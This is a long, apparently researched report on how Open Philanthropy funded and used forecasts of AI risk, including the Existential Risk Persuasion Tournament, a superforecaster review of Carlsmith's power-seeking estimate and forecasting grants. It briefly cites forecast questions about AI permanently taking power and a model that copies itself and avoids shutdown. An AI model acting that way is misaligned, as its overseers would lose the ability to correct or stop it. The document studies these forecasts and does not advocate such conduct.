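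Another reader, Shay Ben Moshe, asked whether any entry had changed a judge's central estimate or distribution or had clarified a crux, the three kinds of influence listed in the rules. Nobody from Open Philanthropy answered in that discussion. The announcement of the winners did not include new ranges to compare with those from March or connect any essay with a grant. The judges could have recorded their credences before and after reading the finalists, and Open Philanthropy could have published them without names, as it had the first ranges.

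A small change in Open Philanthropy's probabilities could still have made the contest worthwhile. By Cotton-Barratt's reasoning about short and long timelines, a change of four percentage points would make a funder's grants about 0.16% more valuable. On Open Philanthropy's $168 million for AI safety and related work in 2024, that gain would be worth about $270,000, slightly more than the prizes cost. This estimate leaves out the judges' time, and few funders adjust their budgets so precisely to a probability. Nobody outside Open Philanthropy could have detected a change of that size from its grants.

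Mowshowitz expected most of the effort to be wasted, because readers did not know which points the judges had found useful and which they had rejected. To decide which winning essays to review, he set up a Manifold market for each one on whether he would later think the review had been a good use of his time. Based on the markets' forecasts, he read Pope's essay and wrote a response. He did not expect to review four of the others unless he got unusually good feedback.

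Schukraft thought the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI came from outside the contest, in FRI's report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The report received a separate $75,000 award.

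## 2022 to 2025: a forecasting tournament that challenged the funder's view

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to test whether well-informed people who disagreed about the risk of human extinction would come closer to agreement if they were paid to debate it. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. The 172 questions ranged from the price of hydrogen in 2024 to the chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100.

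### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. Each mixed team then read the arguments of another mixed team before its members made their final forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could not wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), it offered bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. A superforecaster who put the chance of extinction at 1% could still do well by predicting that the typical expert would say 6%. FRI could score such predictions as soon as the tournament ended, but this scoring rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, which can be wrong even when they are predictable.

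The participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have understood both sides' arguments better. Their own views may also have been more typical of the group, so they could predict well by assuming that others thought as they did. The people most worried about AI tended to overestimate how worried everyone else was, which fits this second explanation.

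The two groups also differed in ways that had little to do with expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. FRI had trouble recruiting experts, and 51% of those who joined dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement suspected that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone.

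### The probabilities

FRI asked about both extinction and catastrophe, which it defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These are the median forecasts for 2100, with experts on AI in the right-hand column for the AI questions:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
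| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed more about AI, in percentage points, than about any other risk. If a grant's value is proportional to the risk of extinction from AI, a funder who adopts the superforecasters' median should value the grant at about an eighth of what the AI experts' median implies. That difference could be enough to make malaria nets look like a better use of the money.

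The superforecasters' low forecast for extinction from AI would be a weaker reason to move money from AI to other extinction threats than to spend less on all of them. Their median was 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens, which made extinction from AI 38 times as likely as extinction from an engineered disease. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is a standard work on existential risk, put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at only three times the risk from engineered pandemics. The superforecasters' ratio was also about three for the less severe catastrophe they forecast. A funder that cared mainly about extinction and believed the superforecasters might therefore spend less on extinction risks overall but give AI a larger share.

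Estimates this small are sensitive to how the question is asked. When FRI asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be weaker in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader who had raised the point agreed, but replied that even a thousandfold drop would make a massive difference. FRI had not tested the effect on experts or superforecasters.

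Participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risk. Arguments about AI alone are unlikely to explain this pattern. Some people may find any kind of disaster more plausible than others do.

### Why few people changed their minds

FRI reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite financial incentives for persuading others. Several participants discussed the reasons under the announcement. One thought experts were biased towards overrating risks and superforecasters towards underrating them, and wondered if strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. The same participant thought the high dropout rate had also contributed, but less.

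Other reasons were more mundane. A participant recalled spending 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics. Replies often came more than a week later, when the participant had forgotten the details and had to rely on notes. Other people's notes were often hasty and hard to read, and most of the dozen team members were anonymous. Someone else had never had a conversation in a comment thread that changed both people's minds, and had wanted to set up calls.

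If these complaints explain the result, a better-designed debate might have produced more agreement. FRI's researchers also suspected a deeper cause, that people may search more freely for evidence that confirms their views when no result will arrive soon enough to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI did give unusually extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. That pattern could also arise without bias, since someone can expect AI to be ordinary until 2030 and very dangerous by 2060.

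### The award from Open Philanthropy

FRI released its report in July 2023. In September, Schukraft announced the $75,000 award, which was 50% more than either first prize in the AI Worldviews Contest. He gave the same motive for the award as for the contest. He did not say which result made the XPT the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI, or whether it had changed anyone's credence.

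The low estimates would not have been new to Open Philanthropy, whose staff had been answering sceptics for years. The XPT added evidence that the disagreement persisted after months of discussion between superforecasters and experts. Someone who thinks the danger is obvious once people study the arguments should expect such discussion to make superforecasters worried, and most did not become so. The experts did not change their minds either, which is a similar problem for someone who thinks the danger is obviously small, but less of a problem for a funder that already agreed with the experts.

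Schukraft disclosed that Open Philanthropy had not paid for the XPT specifically. In October 2021, however, it had supported planning work by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his research on superforecasting, who became FRI's chief scientist. In December 2022 it recommended two grants totalling $6.3 million over three years for FRI's later research. These grants came seven months before the report, so the published findings cannot have prompted them.

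### The superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report

A second challenge was aimed directly at a number that both funders had used. The Future Fund had arranged for Good Judgment's superforecasters to review Carlsmith's six-step estimate, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. The superforecasters first read the report and answered a survey individually. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another, and reopened them in May 2023 for final changes. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compared the resulting medians with his own figures:

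| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build sufficiently capable AI systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some unsafe systems do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
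| Overall probability | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps, which together come to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. They were far more optimistic about the last three, which come to 0.5% on their figures and 25% on his. The largest difference was over whether people could stop AI systems that had already done great harm. In Bates's survey, too, most of the gap between experts and everyone else came from a single step about containing such a system.

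The final step forecasters were asked about is whether a future in which AI systems have permanently taken power from humanity is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely an ethical question, and he saw little reason to defer to anyone's forecasting skill on it.

The overall figure also depends on how Good Judgment asked for it. The product of the six medians is 0.2%, while the median of the forecasters' overall probabilities is 1%. In answer to two simpler questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if AGI arrived by 2070, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying those gives 2.4%. The deadlines and definitions differ, but a funder could still have cited the same forecasters for either 0.2% or 2.4%, a twelvefold difference.

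The 6% is the easiest to compare with the funders' published figures. It is slightly above the bottom of the 5% to 50% range that Open Philanthropy's panel gave for the same condition. It is also below 7%, so an entrant who had persuaded Beckstead to adopt it would have won $500,000. On this wording, the superforecasters disagreed strongly with the typical concerned expert but were no more sceptical than some of Open Philanthropy's judges.

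Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to defer to numbers alone on long-range questions. And he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would put the risk lower than he did. But he noted that good forecasters' greatest advantage may be in how they weigh considerations, which seldom shows in a written argument.

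Carlsmith recognised that he could not completely ignore the result, for the same reason that Beckstead could not consistently expect his contest to raise his credence. Suppose, with invented figures, that Carlsmith began at 10%, saw an 80% chance that the superforecasters would give a lower estimate than his, and would have moved to 20% if they hadn't. To be consistent, he would have to move to 7.5% if they did. The more confidently he had expected them to disagree, the smaller this change would be. He thought he would have expected the disagreement, but he had not written down a forecast.

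David Mathers, who had also taken part in the dispute over the contest's judges, commented that the review deserved far more attention because it was mostly an outside check on what large effective altruist organisations believed was the best use of their money. The post received almost no other comments.

### The search for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a smaller study to find out why the two sides disagreed. Open Philanthropy had recommended a $150,000 grant for a project bringing together forecasters who disagreed about the danger from AI. According to FRI, the 22 participants included a worried group, all experts, who gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, who gave it a 0.12% chance.

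The participants were asked to find cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers they expected to change their beliefs most. One of the best was whether ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by 2030 that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The worried group's median forecast was 28.3%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

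Yet FRI estimated that one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. This is partly because a "no" would change neither side's forecast much. If a "yes" on the ARC question would raise a worried person's forecast from 20% to 25%, and that person gives "yes" a 28.3% chance, a "no" can lower the forecast only to about 18%. A sceptic who would move from 0.12% to 1% on a "yes" would barely move on a "no", having already expected it. Both could be reasonable and still disagree widely in 2030.

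The groups nearly agreed about the risk over a much longer period. FRI asked how likely AI was to severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, by causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low reported well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Many sceptics therefore took the danger seriously but did not expect it this century, and a funder who agreed with them would have good reason to save its money or spend it on something else first.

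Neither side moved much towards the other during the study. FRI's researchers later published it in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), with a subtitle that describes it as an exploration of the limits of this kind of collaboration. The participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them is weak evidence about opinion in general.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

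By the middle of 2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports the probability each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
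| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were more surprised. The experts had given each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. The results were not independent, and neither were the questions in Steinhardt's contest. If they had been independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for trusting the experts on AI progress. If the results all reflect a single surprise, the combined ratio is closer to three.

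The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts had again expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters, which this time made them less accurate. Their better results on AI may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about technology that happened to be right for AI.

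Across the 38 questions, FRI found no meaningful difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. Both did much better than educated members of the public. Individually, though, neither superforecasters nor experts could beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the existing trend. Many of the questions favoured such rules because they asked about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

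FRI had hoped these results would show whose forecasts about extinction deserved more trust, but it found no significant relationship between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of any long-range risk. The next large group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

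### Whether the misses discredit the low risk estimates

One argument for dismissing the superforecasters' 0.38% is that their AI forecasts that can be checked so far were wrong. They missed in the same direction on all four AI measures, which suggests that their usual method of starting from past rates of change works badly for AI. That method made an AI gold medal in mathematics look nearly impossible three years before it happened, and it may also underestimate the chance of a catastrophe. The main reason to listen to superforecasters about AI was their record, but the experts now have a better record on AI. Berger drew a similar conclusion about the rate of progress in his 2025 letter.

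The argument for keeping the low estimates is that they did not depend much on slow AI progress. Good Judgment's superforecasters already gave an 80% chance to sufficiently capable AI by 2070, more than Carlsmith did. Raising that to 100% would multiply their overall estimate by only 1.25. On their simpler questions, becoming certain of AGI by 2070 would raise the chance of catastrophe from 2.4% to 6%. Either change is much smaller than the eightfold gap on extinction in the XPT. These were not necessarily the same superforecasters, but the XPT results also support the argument. The most worried third of participants and the least worried third had almost identical forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2030, so a surprise on those tests counts against both groups' forecasts.

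Faster progress may also change the probability of the other steps, in which case that defence fails. If powerful systems arrive in five years instead of thirty, researchers have less time to learn to control them, and governments have less time to prepare. A superforecaster who gave a 5% chance to humanity permanently losing power may have been picturing a slow change with many warnings. If so, the benchmark results are a reason to reconsider that estimate, which is for the most important step, though they don't show what the new estimate should be.

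The superforecasters' misses are therefore better evidence against deferring to them than for any particular higher estimate of the risk. A funder that lowered its own estimate only out of deference to them should now partly reverse the change, but a funder that was convinced by their arguments about control has much less reason to.

### From the tournament to a grant programme

FRI has named one public case in which the XPT affected grants. It says it was told that the tournament partly inspired a request for proposals on AI benchmarks that Open Philanthropy opened in late 2023. The benchmarks were to measure AI agents built on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. These agents carry out tasks over many steps, for instance by browsing the web or running software. Open Philanthropy had funded $25 million in grants through the request by the time it closed in July 2024.

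Cotra did most of the drafting. She wrote that some experts expected AI agents to outperform human professionals at nearly everything within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest impact. She argued that existing benchmarks could not settle the disagreement because most of them tested chatbots on self-contained questions. She wanted tasks from real occupations, the hardest of which would take a human specialist at least a few hours. She thought that strong results should make sceptics more worried and that weak results should reassure worried people for the time being.

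Open Philanthropy cites the XPT to support the claim that "debate doesn't tend to lead to much agreement". A footnote gives median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 of 7.5% among the most worried third of participants and 0.01% among the least worried third. Both groups expected the best system to score about 87% on MATH and 89% on MMLU by 2030. Because they expected the same scores despite a 750-fold difference in their extinction forecasts, the actual scores will not show which group is right about extinction. AI systems had already reached 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, which left the test almost no room to measure further progress.

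Another footnote cites FRI's study of disagreement, which was then unpublished. Open Philanthropy treats the ARC question as preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic tests can change people's minds, because the two groups forecast different answers and the sceptics said a positive answer would make them more concerned. The programme was meant to bring experts much closer together, but the same study suggests that a single test result would usually change their views only slightly.

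The citations show that the drafters knew the results and found them useful for their argument. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, commented on an early draft, and Prieto, who had checked the Metaculus forecasts of AI progress, contributed ideas. These facts, together with FRI's account of what it was told, make some influence likely. The influence was unusual, however, because Open Philanthropy used the tournament's pattern of agreement and disagreement to decide what to measure, and did not use its probabilities to estimate the danger. The request would have made equally good sense if the true risk were 0.01% or 7.5%.

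It is harder to say whether the programme would have existed without the XPT. GPT-4 had just shown how quickly language models were improving, and researchers on all sides were complaining about benchmarks for their own reasons. METR was already building tests of the kind the request describes, and the ARC question came from that work. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the centre where METR began. FRI's participants did not invent such tests, but they may have shown that the tests mattered to people who disagreed.

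Even a modest contribution could be worth a lot. Suppose the XPT made the programme ten percentage points more likely, and the $25 million did 20% more good there than it would have elsewhere. The contribution would then be worth $500,000, nearly seven times the prize. The ten points and the 20% are both guesses, and Open Philanthropy has not published anything that would help estimate them more precisely.

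Most of the grants were for building tests. Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based work by software engineers, managers and accountants. FRI received $100,000 to work with Steinhardt's laboratory on a benchmark of how well language models forecast. Open Philanthropy did not accept proposals for more tournaments like the XPT under this request. Those belonged under a companion request on studying and forecasting the effects of language models, which closed after $2 million in grants. One of those grants funded a panel of experts to forecast AI's abilities and economic impact.

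## 2019 to 2025: funders pay for the platforms they consult

FRI's $75,000 award was small beside the ordinary grants that Open Philanthropy made to forecasting groups. These nine awards include the largest:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Metaculus | $100,000 | Forecasts on the future of machine learning |
| September 2021 | ARLIS, University of Maryland | $7.99 million over two years | Two forecasting platforms for policymakers |
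| May 2022 | Metaculus | $5.5 million | Improving the platform and its services |
| December 2022 | FRI | $6.31 million over three years | Research on forecasting, including a new platform |
| April 2023 | Metaculus | $3 million | Improving the platform |
| April 2024 | Metaculus | $2.75 million | Improving the platform |
| May 2024 | Sage | $550,000 | Forecasting software |
| August 2024 | RAND Corporation | $3.4 million over two years | A platform to inform RAND's work |
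| February 2025 | FRI | $10.08 million over three years | Research on forecasting and its use in policy |

Several of the dates come from Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Forecasting"*. The nine awards add up to about $39.7 million. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting*, which describes the programme as of November 2025, lists a total of over $44 million across 31 grants. FRI, Metaculus, ARLIS and RAND received almost 90% of that.

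A grant to the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) supported two forecasting platforms, one of which was INFER. According to Open Philanthropy's *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms*, they were to help answer policymakers' questions. RAND, a large American policy research organisation, received its money as a gift. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* explains that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the gift as he wished and chose a platform for professional forecasters and RAND's own staff. Open Philanthropy also supported Sage's work on Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions, two tools that help people record predictions and practise making them.

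The $44 million excludes some forecasting work that Open Philanthropy paid for from its AI budget. It gave FRI $1,071,000 over two years for the panel of AI experts mentioned above. It gave Metaculus $532,400 for tournaments between people and language models, through the same request for proposals on benchmarks that the XPT partly inspired.

The FTX Future Fund also gave a grant to Metaculus, which used it in October 2022 to open a tournament with Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems. Forecasters predicted 30 measures, including carbon dioxide emissions, nuclear stockpiles and the performance of supercomputers, at 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. The prize pool was $20,000. When a reader asked whether winners would still be paid if Metaculus had to return the grant, Metaculus promised that they would.

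### The $15.9 million figure

Coefficient Giving reportedly made $15.9 million in forecasting grants in 2025. Its published awards account for most of that. The largest by far is $10.08 million to FRI. Open Philanthropy also gave $356,000 to FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasting tools, for research on generating forecasting questions automatically; $610,000 to Mantic, to improve forecasting by language models; and $200,000 to the Swift Centre, for workshops with British policymakers. If all four grants date from 2025, they total $11.2 million.

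The programme's running totals lead to a similar figure. An earlier version of Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting*, apparently from before the Metaculus grant of April 2024, lists a total of over $26 million. By November 2025 the total had risen by about $18 million. Metaculus, Sage and RAND received $6.7 million of this in 2024, which leaves about $11 million for 2025.

The remaining $4 million to $5 million could be grants that Coefficient Giving made late in the year or had not yet published. It was then inviting proposals on the use of AI in forecasting and expected to award $8 million to $10 million for them. So $15.9 million is plausible, but the awards published by November are not enough to confirm it.

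The 2025 figure of $15.9 million also makes the year look more unusual than it was, because it counts all three years of FRI's grant at once. Spreading the grant evenly over three years lowers the figure to about $9.2 million. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion that year, so even the full $15.9 million would be at most 1.6% of the total.

### Whom the forecasts were for

Open Philanthropy said it wanted to use Metaculus's forecasts itself. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* justifies the $5.5 million grant on the grounds that it would give "Open Philanthropy, our grantees, and many others" better tools for planning, with extreme risks from AI and from synthetic pathogens as examples. The next two grants, described in Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* and *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*, were for forecasts in "domains relevant to Open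 Philanthropy's work", to help people in those fields make better decisions.

The stated purposes of the other large grants do not mention the funder's own decisions. ARLIS's work was meant for policymakers, and RAND's platform was for RAND itself. Open Philanthropy described FRI's 2022 grants as support for research that would improve public policy and reduce existential risk. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* gives a similar purpose and adds research on early warning signs and on why existential risks are so hard to forecast. Funders could still read the results, and Open Philanthropy did.

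In a comment on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024), David Mathers, who did some professional forecasting for Good Judgment, suggested that Open Philanthropy might be funding forecasting mainly because it needed good forecasts for its other grants. Benjamin Tereick, who ran the programme, confirmed that this had partly motivated past grants and expected it to be important in future ones.

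Another reader, Nick Whitaker, thought that a funder who mostly cared about AI timelines should subsidise prediction markets on them. This would buy forecasts more directly than a general grant to a platform does, and would give the funder more control over the questions.

### The 2024 forecasting programme

Open Philanthropy's AI governance team had handled its forecasting grants for years before Tereick arrived in August 2023 to take them over. He had previously worked on forecasts of existential risk at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. Prieto, who had scored both the Metaculus tournament and his colleagues' predictions, then moved from the governance team to work with him full-time. The following February, Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program* that forecasting was now an official grant area, staffed by the two of them.

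They wanted to fund projects that would get more decision-makers to use forecasts or produce accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly influence decisions. Tereick was not yet sure which kind of project was most promising and expected to try several. The programme could make grants relevant to global health as well as catastrophic risks, though it was administratively part of the catastrophic risks side, where most of the earlier work had been done.

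The same two people also ran Open Philanthropy's internal forecasting services. Tereick said this part of the work would be less public, with occasional publications such as Prieto's 2022 study. Combining the roles had an advantage, because someone who helps grantmakers use forecasts learns which ones they need and can then pay outside groups to produce them.

It also put the team in an awkward position. A colleague deciding how much to trust a Metaculus forecast might well ask the people who recommended Metaculus's grants. They would know more about its record than almost anyone, but their recommendations would look bad if the forecasts turned out to be useless. Prieto's scoring of the Metaculus tournament suggests he was willing to publish bad news about a grantee, at least before he joined the new team.

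Coefficient Giving closed the programme's fund in March 2026, but it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. In those cases, the people who consult the forecasts may also decide whether to pay for them.

### Dependence on one payer

A funder that pays for the forecasts it consults may end up hearing its own opinions. This can happen in four ways:

- The forecasting group depends on the funder's money and avoids displeasing it.
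- The funder influences which questions the group asks.
- The forecasters belong to the funder's community and read the same sources.
- The funder treats their agreement with it as new evidence, and so counts one opinion twice.

Only the first two require any money to change hands.

Metaculus had the most reason to worry about renewal. Its three large grants came about a year apart, each smaller than the one before, and as of November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of grants included no later award to the platform. FRI was more secure because each of its two main grants covered three years.

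Suppose a hypothetical platform spends $4 million a year and gets $3 million of it from one foundation. If publishing an embarrassing result raised the chance of losing that grant by five percentage points, the platform's expected loss would be $150,000, which could easily be more than a client pays for a tournament. The platform's managers could notice this even if nobody at the foundation complained.

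The funder has much less at stake. Tereick estimated that about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending had gone to forecasting, so it could stop paying for a platform with little effect on its budget.

The share of Metaculus's income that came from Open Philanthropy is not public, so it is hard to say how dependent Metaculus was on that funding. Metaculus also runs tournaments and provides forecasts for organisations that pay for them. One critic of the 2024 programme asked how much Metaculus earned from clients as opposed to grants. Will Aldred, who disclosed that he worked for Metaculus, asked why commercial clients should matter. The critic explained and asked again, but got no figure.

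A commenter who welcomed the programme thought that this kind of forecasting got almost no money from outside effective altruism. Good Judgment, which sells its forecasts, is an exception. The same commenter recalled hearing in January 2023 that Open Philanthropy would make no new forecasting grants until it had hired someone to run them. Metaculus still received $3 million that April. If the recollection is right, an established grantee could get its funding renewed while new applicants had almost nowhere to apply.

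Forecasters on Metaculus have little reason to care who funds the platform, because changing a forecast to please Open Philanthropy would worsen their expected score. Pressure from a funder would more likely affect the staff, who decide what to ask, how to word it and which results to publicise.

That protection is weaker for longer-term questions. In the Our World in Data tournament, Metaculus offered prizes for accuracy on the 1-year and 3-year forecasts. For the 10-, 30- and 100-year forecasts, it offered prizes for convincing analysis instead, because the answers would come too late. Someone has to decide which analysis is convincing, so that person's opinions affect who wins.

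### The choice of questions

An accurate forecast can still mislead a funder if it answers the wrong question. Open Philanthropy listed four themes for the AI tournament on Metaculus and Hypermind, and none was about whether people can control AI systems. Even with perfect answers to all 111 questions, Open Philanthropy would have learned much more about AI timelines than about the chance of catastrophe.

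A funder who believes rapid progress is the main danger will tend to commission questions about progress. If the answers keep showing rapid progress, the funder may also become more confident that it is dangerous, although no question tested that. Scoring cannot reveal this problem, because it covers only the questions that were asked.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Answers from Good Judgment's superforecasters to different versions of the catastrophe question implied probabilities from 0.2% to 2.4%. A funder who commissioned only one version could have got a low or high number unintentionally.

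The questions Open Philanthropy said it wanted forecast moved closer to its own needs over time. The earlier version of *Forecasting* said the organization hoped to fund tournaments on crucial questions "including — but not restricted to" those that would inform its other work. By November 2025, *Forecasting* no longer included that qualification and put more emphasis on existential and global catastrophic risks.

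Funders need some control over the questions for the forecasts to be useful. Hobbyists on their own mostly forecast what they find entertaining, while a grantmaker needs answers to particular, often dull questions. One reader of the 2024 announcement argued that the questions policymakers need probably shouldn't be public. But private forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, so outsiders may learn the least about the forecasts that matter most to a decision.

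A funder could reduce its influence and still keep the questions relevant by letting critics write some of them. FRI's study of disagreement about AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, came close to this because both sceptics and worried experts looked for questions that would change their minds.

### Forecasters from the funder's community

Many people who forecast AI have other connections to the foundations that use their forecasts. Eli Lifland, for example, compiled Samotsvety's forecasts for the FTX Foundation and took part in Steinhardt's contest, which Open Philanthropy paid for. He was affiliated with Sage before it received its $550,000.

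On Metaculus, 27 people forecast the size of Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2021. Their median was $50.3 million, and the actual total was $64.1 million, well within the range they considered likely. Charles (2021) asked a similar question four years ahead, *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction in 2025?*, and 23 people answered.

The last estimate on the 2025 question was $75.5 million. Coefficient later said it had committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and training. The categories may not match, but if they are similar, even people who followed the funder closely lacked inside knowledge of its plans and badly underestimated how fast its AI giving would grow.

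Metaculus reports that between January 2023 and August 2025, winners donated $21,966 of their pr

ize money to funds and charities associated with effective altruism. The Long-Term Future Fund and GiveWell were among the ten most popular. Some successful forecasters therefore supported such causes, but it is hard to tell how common they were without knowing how much prize money the other winners kept.

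Studies that recorded who took part provide better data. In the XPT, the experts were more worried about AI than the superforecasters and far more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup. Samotsvety's full group put the odds of catastrophe about twice as high as its five less engaged members did.

People who find AI frightening have a good reason to join a movement that works on it, so some of the difference may come from beliefs they held before joining rather than from group loyalty. With only 11 forecasters, one or two unusual people could also account for much of the difference. Still, a funder that consulted only its own community would probably hear higher estimates than one that looked elsewhere, whether or not it paid anyone.

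### Counting one opinion twice

A funder that already has a view can easily overestimate how much a crowd's agreement should strengthen it. Suppose the funder puts the chance of AGI by some date at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. It then reads two forecasts, each of which alone would justify doubling the odds. If the forecasts are independent, the odds rise to 2 to 4 and then to 4 to 4, or 50%. If the second forecaster repeated the first one's opinion, the odds should stop at 2 to 4, or 33%.

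Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose a forecaster predicts early AGI 60% of the time when it is coming early and 30% of the time when it isn't. A prediction of early AGI from this forecaster doubles the odds that it is coming early. Suppose a second forecaster copies the first half the time and otherwise thinks independently. After the first predicts early AGI, the second will also predict it 80% of the time if it is coming early and 65% of the time if it isn't, so the second prediction multiplies the odds by only 80/65, or about 1.23.

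| The second forecaster | Odds after both forecasts | Funder's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks independently | 1.00 | 50% |
| Copies the first half the time | 0.62 | 38% |
| Always copies the first | 0.50 | 33% |

Copying half the time removes well over half of the second forecast's effect, because 38% is closer to 33% than to 50%.

The error is larger if the shared opinion began with the funder. Suppose a foundation started at 11%, read its own researcher's report and rose to 20%. A forecasting platform then gives an early date because its members have read the same report. If the members added no information of their own, the foundation should stay at 20%. Treating the platform as a new source would count the report twice and raise the foundation's estimate to 33%.

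Something like this could have happened in 2022, when Beckstead and most of Samotsvety's forecasters had at least skimmed the same report by Carlsmith. But Samotsvety's forecasters gave such widely varying answers that they clearly did not all take them from Carlsmith.

When forecasters have all read the same report, their agreement can be evidence for its argument if they would have rejected a bad argument. But then they are acting as reviewers of the report, and the funder should ask how often they reject arguments of that kind, since approval from a reviewer who accepts everything provides no information.

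The same problem limits the value of a large crowd. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *ρ*, the average of *n* equally good forecasters is about as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 25 forecasters are worth about 3.0 independent forecasters, 100 are worth about 3.3, and a million are worth hardly any more. This would fit Prieto's finding that forecasts did not score better on questions with more forecasters, since every question had at least 25.

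Forecasts by language models may make the problem worse. Models trained on much the same text could agree with one another, and with the people who wrote it, for that reason alone. A funder that added them to a human crowd might get a cheaper forecast without much new evidence.

Funders can address double counting in a few simple ways that don't require better forecasters. They can write down their own credence before looking at a forecast, ask forecasters what they read, and collect some forecasts before handing out the standard reports. They can also report forecasts from people inside and outside the community separately, as Samotsvety did.

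### Whether the money biased the forecasts

Open Philanthropy had a structural conflict of interest because it consulted groups whose budgets it could raise or cut. The conflict would exist even if every forecast were honest. To show bias, someone would need evidence that the money changed a forecast, a question or a decision to publish.

In its grant descriptions, Open Philanthropy published purposes and amounts, but not whether it could suggest questions, see results early or object to publication. ARLIS and Hypermind staff reviewed the descriptions of their own awards before Open Philanthropy published them. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it means those descriptions aren't independent accounts of the relationship.

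Contracts are less visible than grants because Open Philanthropy only occasionally publishes them, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament*. Contracts are also the natural way to buy answers to particular questions, so the public record may omit many of the forecasts that Open Philanthropy influenced most and some that it relied on most.

Disclosure by individuals was better. In the discussion of the 2024 programme, several people who worked in forecasting said so before defending the field. Metaculus named the Future Fund when it announced the Our World in Data tournament. Readers can learn from these disclosures who might have a motive to be less than truthful, but not whether anyone was.

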